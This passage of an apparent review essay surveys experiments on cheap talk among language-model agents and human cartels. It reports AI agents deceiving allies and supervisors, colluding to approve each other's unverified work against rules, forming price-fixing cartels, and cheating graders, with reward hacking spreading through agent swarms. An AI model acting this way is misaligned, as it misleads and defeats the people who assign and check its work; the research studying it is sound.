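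When the experimenters multiplied the pot by 4 instead, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview went from 0% to 100% in this version, which Madmoun and Lahlou take as evidence that their findings extend to more advanced models. But with a multiplier of 4 and four players, each contributed token returns exactly one token to the agent who gave it, so agents lose nothing by contributing and there is no longer a dilemma. The reported payoff of 480 with full contributions also matches six rounds of play, not ten, which would yield 800.

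*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) kept the dilemma but used newer models. Five copies of a model played for 20 rounds without punishment, and each contributed token returned 0.32 tokens to the contributor. On average across six models, agents contributed something 59% of the time without communication and 92% of the time with public messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always contributed something, but public messages raised its average contribution from 10 tokens to all 20.

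Private messages between pairs of agents raised the rate only to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less often with private messages alone (31.5% of the time) than with no messages (55.5%). Seyedin and colleagues think that public messages create norms, while private ones encourage side deals. Public messages can become common knowledge, which private ones can't. The suppliers and shops in the laboratory market also coordinated better when everyone could hear.

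In these percentages, contributing one token counts as cooperation, and each percentage comes from only five games. Seyedin and colleagues ran the silent game in two separate experiments, and Gemini contributed 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other. Grok 3's jump from 4.5% to 95% with public messages is too large to dismiss as this kind of variation, but smaller differences between models might not replicate.

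### Steadier play

The largest of these experiments used much smaller models. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma;
- a stag hunt;
- snowdrift, which ranks the outcomes as Kim and Lee's game of chicken does;
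- harmony, in which cooperating is always the better choice.

The researchers presented each game in six ways, such as a business decision or a matter of international relations, without naming it. They ran 100 pairs for every combination of model, game and presentation, with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairs. With messages, each agent wrote one sentence before each round, and neither saw the other's until both had written.

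Lorè and colleagues mainly measured how often agents changed their action from one round to the next. Agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, 71 showed a statistically clear fall in switching and five showed a clear rise.

Qwen and Granite account for much of this. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched actions after every round. An agent choosing at random would switch at most half the time. These agents alternated even in the harmony game, where switching away from cooperation could only lose them points. Both members of a pair usually switched together, so they moved between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Tit-for-tat can't produce that pattern, because two agents who copy each other would stay on the same action once they matched. Lorè and colleagues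 suggest that the models may simply tend not to repeat their last answer.

Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 14.5 in Gemma and 8.3 in Falcon. The average fall across all four models is 45 points.

The effect on cooperation divides the same way. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and hunted stag in the stag hunt.

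| Model | Dilemma, no messages | Dilemma, messages | Stag hunt, no messages | Stag hunt, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 43.7% | 90.5% | 47.9% | 92.4% |
| Granite | 48.3% | 75.6% | 57.2% | 85.7% |
| Gemma | 71.8% | 82.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Falcon | 70.5% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 86.2% |

An agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting cooperates half the time, so getting it to settle on cooperation makes a large difference. In the stag hunt, Gemma and Falcon mostly hunted stag even without messages, and messages hardly changed what they did. This stag hunt is also an easy game to coordinate in. Hunting stag pays 5 together and 0 alone, while hunting rabbits pays 3 or 1 depending on the partner. Stag is the better bet once an agent is more than one-third sure that its partner will hunt stag, whereas Artemis and Calliope had to be more than seven-eighths sure.

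In the dilemma, messages raised cooperation in all four models. The agents played repeatedly and didn't know when the game would end, so a conditional promise could make sense. The models also cooperated often without messages, which suggests that they weren't simply maximising their score.

#### Replacing messages with irrelevant text

Lorè and colleagues tested whether messages make an agent steadier because it learns something about its partner's plans or just because it has more text to read. They replayed each decision from games in which agents had exchanged messages, changing only the latest message.

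Sometimes they deleted the message, and sometimes they put in a few facts unrelated to the game, beginning with "The sky is blue." They labelled these facts either as extra text or as a message from the partner. Each time, they recorded the probability that the model would choose each action and calculated how often it should switch actions between rounds. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of text reduced expected switching by, compared with no message. A negative number means that expected switching increased.

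| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Irrelevant facts, labelled as extra text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant facts, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Remarks about the sky had as much effect on Falcon as a real message did, and more than half as much on Qwen. Coordination can't explain this part of the effect, because the remarks carried no information about what the partner would do.

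But what the partner appeared to say did matter. When the irrelevant facts seemed to come from the partner, every model was less steady than with a real message, by 21 points in Qwen and 5 in Falcon. In Qwen, however, the agent's own message had as much effect as the partner's when the researchers relabelled it as coming from the partner. Qwen seems to respond to a sensible message that appears to come from a partner, whether or not it reveals the partner's actual plan.

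Lowe and colleagues recommended this kind of test for trained agents, but it measures only the immediate effect of the latest message. Granite's switching fell by 74 points in the full games, yet its partner's latest message made almost no difference in the replays. Earlier messages, or Granite's own, may already have made it switch less. The replays all started from games with messages, so their histories already included any such effects.

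A second set of replays varied the partner's last action as well as its message. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a selfish message raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points if the partner had just cooperated and lowered it by 24 points if the partner had just defected. The models' responses to a message depended on what the partner had just done, as a sensible listener's would.

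Lorè and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity in Qwen and Falcon that separated messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones, then removed it whenever the agent chose an action. Removing it at one stage of Qwen's processing raised switching in the prisoner's dilemma from 6% to 70%. The models' steadiness seems to depend on this pattern. But the researchers didn't remove random patterns of the same size for comparison, so other kinds of interference might have had a similar effect.

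### Knowing that some words are hidden

El Mir and colleagues used the four-player stag hunt to test what happens when agents can't read every message. They compared three arrangements. In the broadcast, every agent saw every word. In the ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In the star, a central agent saw every word, and the others saw only the central agent's.

They ran each arrangement two ways, either telling the agents what they could see or filtering the messages without mentioning it. Each figure below is the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

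| Arrangement | Agents told | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Agents in the silent ring couldn't hear one of the other three players, yet they still cooperated perfectly. El Mir and colleagues conclude that losing information doesn't destroy cooperation by itself. They think the agents who knew about the restriction began to worry about players they couldn't hear. Such an agent might also wonder what those players had heard, and this doubt can spread as it does in the electronic mail game.

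However, the silent version also removed the number of players from the prompt. Agents read that they belonged to "a group of players" and that everyone had to hunt stag. An agent in the ring who saw two words could reasonably think it was in a group of three and had heard from everybody. El Mir and colleagues could hardly have kept the number in, because an agent who knew there were four players could count the words and notice that one was missing. So the experiment compares agents who know that a word is missing with agents who were given no reason to suspect it.

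In the ordinary game with messages, where agents knew there were four players and saw all the words, groups hunted stag in 77% of rounds. In the broadcast version, agents still saw all the words but weren't told how many players there were, and groups hunted stag in 100% of rounds. Because nothing was hidden from the messages in either version, the difference must come from the wording of the prompt, unless it is chance.

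The researchers made two further changes in the ring and the star. They told agents who knew about the restriction to consider what unseen players might have said, and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question alone could make an agent cautious. In the silent version, they also hid unseen players' past moves, so an agent might never find out who had failed to cooperate. In a fairer test, researchers would tell agents about the restriction in neutral words and show everyone the same history.

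The results held up with other models. El Mir and colleagues repeated the experiments with two other groups, one that included GPT-4o and one that included both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the silent ring produced cooperation in 96% to 100% of cases. But each condition had only 20 games, and each model always played the same position. The researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero, so the 20 runs were nearly identical and give much less evidence than 20 groups of different people would.

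The uninformed agents did well because the players they couldn't hear were also willing to hunt stag. If one of those players had preferred hare, the agents would have hunted stag and earned nothing. So it would be risky to conclude that designers should hide such restrictions.

### Attacks before anyone has read a message

Chupilkin's experiment tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended as soon as either attacked, or after ten periods, though the agents didn't know about this limit. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking a peaceful partner best for an agent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and doing nothing while being attacked.

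The share of games that ended in an attack fell from 65% without communication to 42.5% when agents could send public messages. Chupilkin attributes the fall to signalling and reciprocity, and some of the messages look like attempts at both. One GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it one period in advance.

The timing makes this explanation doubtful. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, but nearly all the attacks came in the first (51 of 52 without communication and 33 of 34 with it). Most of the fall in attacks therefore happened before any agent had received a message.

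The prospect of talking may have made agents more willing to wait. Telling them about a public channel may also have suggested that the game was about cooperation. Or an agent may have tried to match its first move to the peaceful message it was sending. Researchers could test these explanations by offering agents a channel but not delivering their messages.

With communication, the number of agents that attacked fell from 79 out of 160 to 41. But the number of games in which one agent attacked a peaceful partner hardly changed, going from 25 to 27. Almost all the improvement came from games in which both agents would otherwise have attacked. Agents that became more peaceful had no assurance that their partners would too.

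The models also differed greatly. Sonnet never attacked in either version. Across Chupilkin's four experimental conditions, 77 of GPT-5's 80 games ended in attack, so talk can have changed the outcome of only a few. In the version with ten announced periods and no messages, every game with every model ended in an attack. This fits the textbook argument that cooperation unravels from a known last round, and some agents stated that argument explicitly.

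*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), by Liu, Dalton and colleagues, tests even newer models, including GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Groups of identical agents played a stag hunt in turn, each reading earlier agents' reports. Groups of five, which needed three agents to hunt stag, succeeded about 97% of the time even though the experimenters reversed one agent's choice. But an agent's report was also its move, so later agents were responding to actions rather than cheap talk. The experiment also had no version without reports. It shows that these models can coordinate by following one another's moves, but not that non-binding promises would have the same effect.

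Developers have released stronger models since most of these experiments, and the results from older models may not carry over. A stronger model might be better at using messages to coordinate play. It might also be quicker to treat promises in a dilemma as non-binding, as GPT-5's frequent attacks suggest.

Talk may also help less when agents prefer to coordinate on different outcomes. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages generally helped in a prisoner's dilemma, but that coordination in a battle of the sexes stayed lower with messages than without. Among people, even two-way talk improved coordination slightly in that game. The battle of the sexes had fewer runs than the dilemma, so the harm may not be real, but results from the stag hunt may not apply to other games.

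The timing of messages can also matter. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), two agents assigned identical personalities played a continuous prisoner's dilemma. As the delay between messages grew, mutual cooperation fell and then recovered. Making communication faster or slower may therefore not have a consistent effect.

### Sharing a resource

In a shared fishery, agents have to agree on whether to hold back and on how much each may take. Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation of this problem, in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. A pool holds up to 100 units, and in each of 12 rounds every agent privately chooses how much to take. Whatever remains doubles, up to 100, but the pool collapses if it falls below 5.

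Five agents could each take 10 units from a full pool of 100, and the remaining 50 would grow back to 100 by the next round. Over 12 rounds they would harvest 600 units. If each took 20 in the first round, they would get 100 in total and nothing afterwards. An agent that expects the others to empty the pool has little reason to leave anything in it.

In the original simulation, GovSim, agents could negotiate between rounds. According to a summary by Seyedin and colleagues, this communication was critical to sustaining the resource. But it wasn't enough for most models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction sustained the resource, and that most failures came from not thinking through the long-term effects of taking too much. An agent that doesn't see why the group should hold back may not propose a limit, even if it can talk freely.

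Agents also learn everyone's harvest during the talking period, so removing the whole period would stop negotiation and could make it harder to notice who has taken too much. *Theory of Scene* separates these effects by removing the exchange while still showing agents everyone's past harvests. However, it also removes a hint that GovSim can give agents about what would happen if everyone took the same amount, so comparing this version with the original would mix the effect of talk with the effect of the hint.

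*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably produce cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they had nothing to lose by doing so.

People may need communication less than language models do. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) describes another resource-sharing task, in which human groups usually finished with resources left whether or not they could communicate, while LLM groups tended to use everything up. Communication still made little difference to the overall state of the resource in a 1,000-step version with people. The researchers didn't run this version with LLM groups, which had consistently exhausted the resource before step 250.

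## Experiments with language models: lies, coalitions and deals against a third party

Most language-model agents that announced "stag" went on to hunt it. El Mir and colleagues also ran five-round games in which they replaced one of the four agents with a short program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. The rules were the same as before. Each player earned 10 points if all four hunted stag. Otherwise, a player earned 3 points for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag.

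Full cooperation fell from 77% of rounds to 0%, but the payoff rule guaranteed this, so the other three agents' behaviour is more informative. They hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, before they had any reason for doubt, and 43% of the time in the second. In the last three rounds, the rates were 43%, 27% and 38%.

From the second round on, an average of about 38% of the honest agents kept cooperating. El Mir and colleagues say that about half kept cooperating after detecting the betrayal, but their figure averages all five rounds, including the first, when the agents had no betrayal to detect.

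Against this opponent, an agent could do no better than hunt hare. Models that usually gave up on the stag for good averaged 2.42 points a round, almost exactly the average for one failed stag hunt and four hare hunts. Models that usually kept trying for the stag averaged 0.45. One Qwen agent hunted stag again after four failed rounds, reasoning that the others' friendly words "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

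The table shows how often each model hunted hare for the rest of the game after first seeing a player announce stag but hunt hare.

| Model | Groups of four | Groups of five or six |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 62 of 62 | 28 of 28 |
| DeepSeek | 45 of 46 | 29 of 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 17 | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-4o | 27 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen | 11 of 58 | 0 of 32 |
| Llama | 3 of 30 | 1 of 32 |

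Mixtral and DeepSeek differed from Qwen and Llama in groups of every size, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much more forgiving in larger groups. In 12 of its 27 games in groups of four, GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round, before any betrayal could have occurred.

El Mir and colleagues wonder whether training models to be cooperative makes them easy to exploit, though they can't separate the effect of training from the effects of model size or design. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also trained to be helpful, and in groups of four neither kept trying.

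In another version, the program always said "stag" but hunted it only half the time, at random. The honest agents could now benefit from continuing to hunt stag, and would have averaged 5 points a round each if all three had done so. But stag was the better choice for an honest agent only if the other two were at least 60% likely to both hunt it. In the second round, honest agents hunted stag just 62% of the time, so if their choices were independent, the chance that two of them both did was about 38%. An honest agent's best choice therefore depended on how the other two would react to the liar, as well as on what the liar did.

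The honest agents averaged 2.37 points a round and the liar 2.64. El Mir and colleagues describe the difference as a premium for lying, but agents in groups without a liar averaged 8.0, so the lies greatly reduced the liar's own score too.

### Alliances in a game with one winner

A hare hunter in that game has no motive to mislead the others, but players in board games of conquest do. In 2022, Meta built an AI system called Cicero to play Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Over 40 games against people in an online league, Cicero averaged more than twice the human players' score. It combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves, so its score doesn't measure how much its messages helped.

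O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, argue that skill at planning matters more in Diplomacy than skill at coordinating with others. They designed a simpler game, based on Risk, in which talk should matter more. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to capture two particular regions of the map, and the first to do so wins. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player may open one private conversation of up to eight messages, but any deals the players make are non-binding. The player may also place up to two troops on an opponent's territory to help them.

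In one game, the agent playing Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, and allied with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support for several more turns, and then betrayed Blue to win.

The researchers had 40 students and staff from their university play 82 games, each against three AI opponents. They then replayed the same starting positions with AI players only, drawn from six Gemini, Grok and GPT models. The table compares people with the average of these models and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest.

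| | People | Average AI agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals closed without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

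(The paper's introduction gives 73.5% rather than 83.5% for the share of people's negotiations that ended in a deal.)

People and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about equally often but bargained differently. People walked away from more negotiations, made more counteroffers and hardly ever promised troops. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that people are significantly less reliable partners than AI agents, but the difference is clear only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between people and the average agent could be due to chance.

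To measure the effect of the deals, the researchers stopped one agent from negotiating while the other three could still talk to each other. Its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. This shows how much a player loses by being the only one who can't make deals. It doesn't show that talk makes the whole group better off, and talk could hardly do so in a game with a single winner, where an ally's help comes at the expense of the players outside the alliance.

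Instructions to bargain harder or to seek more support each raised an agent's win rate to 30.9%, and an instruction to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. With only 162 starting positions, chance would produce gains this large about 2% to 4% of the time, which is modest evidence when researchers try several instructions. The opponents were also AI agents that accepted most offers without changes, and people might be harder to fool.

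### Deceiving without breaking a promise

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the average agent, but it also sent deceptive messages in more of its negotiations. An agent can do both because it can mislead an ally without breaking a promise, as Yellow did when it concealed its objective. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deceive, the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21% to 83%, while the share of agreements kept fell only from 71% to 62%. Checking only whether agents kept their agreements would have missed most of the change.

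The researchers inferred deception from the reasons that agents wrote privately before acting, which may be incomplete or inaccurate. The agents' instructions also called the negotiation tool "Collude" and suggested forming alliances, so some of the scheming may be a response to that wording.

Agents rarely seem to break their word by accident. A model that announces stag but hunts hare has usually written down a reason for hunting hare. In El Mir and colleagues' games, honest agents acted against their own written reasoning in only 29 of 12,600 cases.

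Models' truthfulness also depends on their circumstances. In *LH-DECEPTION*, one agent worked through a long series of tasks for a supervisor, and a separate auditor then searched the full record for deception. Some of the 11 models tested deceived more than others. Deception increased when events put the working agent under pressure, and it reduced the supervisor's trust. The auditor also found chains of deception, which a test of a single exchange would miss.

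Agents may also fail to carry out a plot. *Colosseum* (2026) gives several agents a joint task and measures whether some of them pursue a hidden goal of their own. It compares the group's result with the best it could have achieved, and analyzes the agents' messages separately. Most models showed some tendency to collude when given a secret channel, but some of this was "collusion on paper", in which agents discussed a plot without acting on it. Counting conspiratorial messages would therefore overstate the harm.

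### Approving each other's work

Losing to an alliance is part of a game of conquest, but agents at work can also make deals at the expense of someone outside the conversation, such as the person who assigned the task. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered agents tools for secret cooperation and described the tools as unfair to everyone else. Most agents accepted the tools when doing so gave them an advantage.

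*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang (2026), tested agents that were not offered such a tool. The figures below come from an account of the experiment in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Two agents worked through a series of ten tasks, such as testing code or searching a database, and judged each other's results. Under the rules, an agent had to reject its partner's work unless it had read the complete log.

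The agents could earn much more by accepting work unread than by following this rule. They could send at most 1,000 characters a turn, while the average log had 5,289, so the rule always required them to reject the work. But 85% to 94% of the work was correct, and both agents earned a bonus whenever a verdict was accurate.

Across ten models, collusion appeared in 94% of the task series and became the norm in 79%. In 66% of all rounds, both agents accepted work that the rule required them to reject. They came to do this in three ways, and the newspaper names the model most closely associated with each.

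| How the agents came to collude | Model | Share of that model's runs |
|---|---|---|
| They openly agreed to accept each other's work | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% |
| One accepted and earned the bonus, and the other followed | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% |
| Both began accepting without discussing it | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% |

If the newspaper describes the bonus correctly, the agents had no coordination problem, because an accurate verdict earned both of them points whatever the partner decided about the other piece of work. An agent that wanted points did better by accepting even if its partner rejected everything. That would explain how pairs running on Claude Opus 4.6 managed without an agreement. It would also make open negotiation weak evidence that talk coordinates agents, because the agents that negotiated had the same reason to accept as the ones that didn't.

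The agents were choosing between a rule and a reward, and talk may have made it easier to treat the rule as optional by showing that a partner consented. When one agent followed the other's lead, it learned from the partner's action that accepting brought a bonus, so it didn't need to believe a promise.

When Shi, Zhang and Yang changed the reward so that agents earned points simply for accepting, whether or not the work was correct, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. Agents maximizing only points should have accepted at least as often. *Rzeczpospolita* suggests that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by treating accuracy as the real goal. A Qwen agent's written reasoning supports this, since it described the instruction as a mere guideline and the reward as depending on accuracy. This explanation may not hold for the other models, but the result is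 another reason to doubt that we can predict what language models will do from a payoff table alone.

This harms whoever relies on the checks. Most of the work was correct, so accepting it usually did no immediate damage, but a pair that accepts everything also lets through the 6% to 15% of results that are wrong.

### Collusion after the reward has gone

If collusion depends on an agreement that benefits both agents, it should end when the benefit does. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested this with three models in Shi, Zhang and Yang's setting. He let pairs of agents start colluding, saved their histories, and restarted the pairs from those histories under different conditions.

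After learning that the reward had stopped, pairs still accepted some of each other's unverified work, including pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement. A penalty had no significant effect. When Cahyono replaced one partner, collusion between the two agents ended, but the remaining agent kept accepting some unverified work even without a reward, while the newcomer accepted none. With the reward in place, the new pair began colluding again, even if the newcomer ran on a different model.

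Erasing the agents' memory ended collusion in every case, while partial memory often sustained it. This suggests that the agents were following the precedent in their own record more than an understanding with a particular partner. By contrast, Cahyono notes that pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error stop colluding when they meet a new rival.

Once the agents could send the evidence that the rule required, pairs that had colluded rejected faulty work as reliably as new agents did. This simple change, which removed the conflict between the rule and the task, worked better than removing the reward.

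### Setting prices with and without messages

Sellers who agree on a high price at their customers' expense have a coordination problem, because each loses money if it keeps to the price and the others don't. But in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets with no message channel, and prices still quickly rose above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose.

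In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) also studied agents that exchanged no messages. Two firms run by Gemini saw the same information about past prices and quantities and decided how much of two products to supply. Jain and Kiran argue from such experiments that the wording of a prompt can itself encourage firms to coordinate. If so, two firms using similar models and instructions might set similar prices without either making an offer.

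The effect of a message channel is clearer when the same market runs with and without one. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used a market in which buyers and sellers can post offers at any time, and a sale takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. Sellers in this market can signal through their prices even when they can't talk, but they colluded more when they could message each other directly. The tendency to collude varied between models and with pressures such as oversight. Fonseca and Normann also found that chat raised the profits of human sellers who could already respond to each other's prices.

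In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, the models' only goal was to maximize profit over the session. Nobody asked them to collude, and they could ignore the chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels and set minimum prices. One seller proposed that all sellers ask 63 in the next round and not undercut each other. The instructions described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, which may have discouraged it from considering whether price-fixing was acceptable, so the results might not carry over to agents with a broader role.

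A proposed minimum price tests Aumann's argument, because a seller that plans to undercut its rivals also wants them to agree to it. One such proposal came up in a simulation by the safety-testing company Andon Labs, in which models run competing vending machines for a year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on the same busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

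GPT-5.6 Sol may have planned to undercut its rivals from the beginning, which is the case Aumann's argument concerns. Or it may have changed its mind when it saw their prices, which is the case Farrell's reply concerns. If the researchers recorded the models' private reasoning before each email, it might show which happened.

### One hundred agents and a shared message board

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), described in The Indian Express, examined a group with many more members to persuade than a pair or small cartel. The researchers gave 100 agents a set of mathematical conjectures to solve and told them not to trick the system that graded their proofs. The agents could use a public message board, a shared library of knowledge and direct messages.

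Some of the agents cheated within an hour. They began when they reached harder conjectures, where an honest proof would have taken more work or might have been beyond them. Other agents learned the method through the library and direct messages, and adopted it. As fewer unsolved conjectures remained, a few agents became reluctant to cheat and started to object. Without being told to, they checked suspicious proofs, warned others in public and in private, organised boycotts, made formal complaints and proposed fixes to the grading.

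The agents thus used the same channels both to cheat and to resist cheating. The DeepMind researchers conclude that developers should give agents attractive channels that people can monitor, because agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones. They also recommend penalties that increase with repeated offences, and rules that the agents help choose.

The experiment shows that an open channel *can* help agents expose cheating, and the messages gave the researchers a record of who did what. But all 100 agents had legitimate channels, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without them. Evidence that agents build hidden channels has to come from elsewhere, such as incidents outside experiments. A single case also can't show whether the objectors reduced total cheating.

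The objectors' messages are not quite cheap talk either, because other agents can check the claim "This proof is false", and a boycotter gives something up. The cheats' messages were also more than promises, since another agent could try the method and see whether it earned credit.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School used controlled comparisons to test how cheating spreads. His agents solved programming problems that came with a faulty automated test. They were told not to get around the test, and could report the fault instead. Some agents saw a record in which a colleague had cheated and the grading system had accepted the result, while others saw only honest work. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), in one experiment 94% of the agents who saw the record of cheating cheated themselves,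 compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns that cheating works and that others do it. Vaid's results suggest that learning that cheating works doesn't fully explain why agents cheat. In another experiment, a reviewing agent rejected almost every improper solution, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

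Vaid then planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents. In networks where each agent had six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, but some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so they can't have learned it from those neighbours. He also compared teams of 7 and 256 to test whether being in a large team or seeing colleagues fail could explain this. Some teams had no record to look at, and some had a record of honest agents whose work had failed the faulty test.

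Newsroom America also reports that warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread. Agents in the DeepMind researchers' swarm also used messages to resist cheating. But most of the agents in Vaid's networks were honest throughout, so the result doesn't show whether warnings would still help once most agents were cheating.

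## Observed cases: cartels and deployed AI agents

Cartels have used cheap talk for more than a century, with much more money at stake than in any laboratory experiment. Their members promise each other to keep prices high, but no court will enforce the promises, and each firm can profit by secretly undercutting the rest. Some cartels also left detailed records of what their members said.

### What cartel members talk about

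In 1927, 14 firms that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States formed a trade association called the Sugar Institute. Genesove and Mullin report in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that the Institute never fixed prices, production quotas or market shares. The rules in its Code of Ethics made price cuts easier to detect. Refiners could choose their own prices, but they had to announce them openly and could not give secret discounts.

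This left open questions, such as whether a refiner that pays a customer's freight bill has cut its price. In a later article, *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), Genesove and Mullin studied detailed notes of the refiners' weekly meetings. The refiners used the meetings to interpret and adapt their rules, to agree on actions that would profit them all, and to work out whether anyone had cheated. They also explained their own plans so that the others wouldn't mistake them for cheating.

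Suppose a refiner wants to sell some damaged sugar cheaply. If its rivals first hear about the low price from a customer, they may think the refiner has broken the rules and cut their own prices. If the refiner tells them beforehand, they can treat the sale as an exception. A refiner that was cheating would also want to be believed, so the explanation isn't self-signaling, but one that reports damaged sugar every week will soon lose credibility.

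Some refiners did cheat, and the others retaliated only mildly. Neither should happen if everyone follows Susan and Roberto's trigger strategy, because the threat of permanent retaliation deters cheating. Genesove and Mullin think formal theories of collusion neglect much of what the meetings were for. Credible threats were the most effective messages in Cooper and Kühn's laboratory markets, but the sellers there already knew exactly what counted as a price cut.

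The lysine cartel of the 1990s is even better documented, because an executive at the American firm Archer Daniels Midland secretly helped the FBI tape its meetings. Lysine is an animal feed additive, and a few American, Japanese and Korean firms made most of the world's supply. According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Andreas* (2000), the firms first agreed on prices and later limited how much each could sell. Each firm reported its sales every month to an executive at Ajinomoto, the largest Japanese producer. A firm that had sold more than its limit by the end of the year was supposed to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs.

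Firms that had sold too little would gain from this punishment, so they had no reason to waive it in a second conversation. But the payments depended on each firm's own sales report, and a firm that had sold too much would save money by reporting less. Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2011) worked out conditions under which firms would nevertheless report truthfully and pay what they owed. They found that the resulting arrangement resembled those of the lysine, citric acid and vitamin cartels.

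Levenstein and Suslow examine communication in a sample of contemporary international cartels and point out that a single conversation or exchange of information can serve more than one purpose. For instance, a monthly sales report can help detect cheating and reassure the other members that the agreement still stands.

### Fares that nobody could buy yet

American airlines in the early 1990s could communicate without meeting. They sent their fares to a shared clearing house, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which passed them on to travel agents and the other airlines. An airline could set a future date for tickets at a new fare to go on sale, then postpone the date or withdraw the fare.

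Suppose an airline wants to raise a $200 fare to $220. If it raises the fare today and its rivals don't follow, it loses passengers. If it instead announces that the $220 fare will start in two weeks, it loses nothing by waiting to see how its rivals respond. If they announce $220 too, they can all go ahead. If one of them announces $210, the first airline can change its announcement to match. Until the date arrives, the announcement is cheap talk, because no passenger pays the new fare and the airline can still withdraw it.

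In 1992, the US Justice Department sued eight airlines and the clearing house, alleging that the airlines had used these announcements to negotiate higher fares and had attached codes to fares to show that fares on different routes were linked. An airline that objected to a rival's discount on one route could cut its own fare on a route that mattered to the rival, and use the code to show why. Crawford's injured partner, by contrast, has to retaliate without words and hope that the other understands.

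The airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop most such announcements. Amalia Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, found that fares fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement. The airlines may have found other ways to coordinate, or they may have charged less while the government was watching them. Either way, it is hard to show that the announcements themselves had kept fares high.

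Aumann's argument is weaker here than in a stag hunt played once. An airline that plans to undercut its rivals would still like them to raise their fares. But its rivals see its current fares almost immediately, so it can't undercut them for long before they respond. The announcements helped airlines agree on a fare, and the published fares then showed whether each airline was charging it.

### Sales reports that nobody can check

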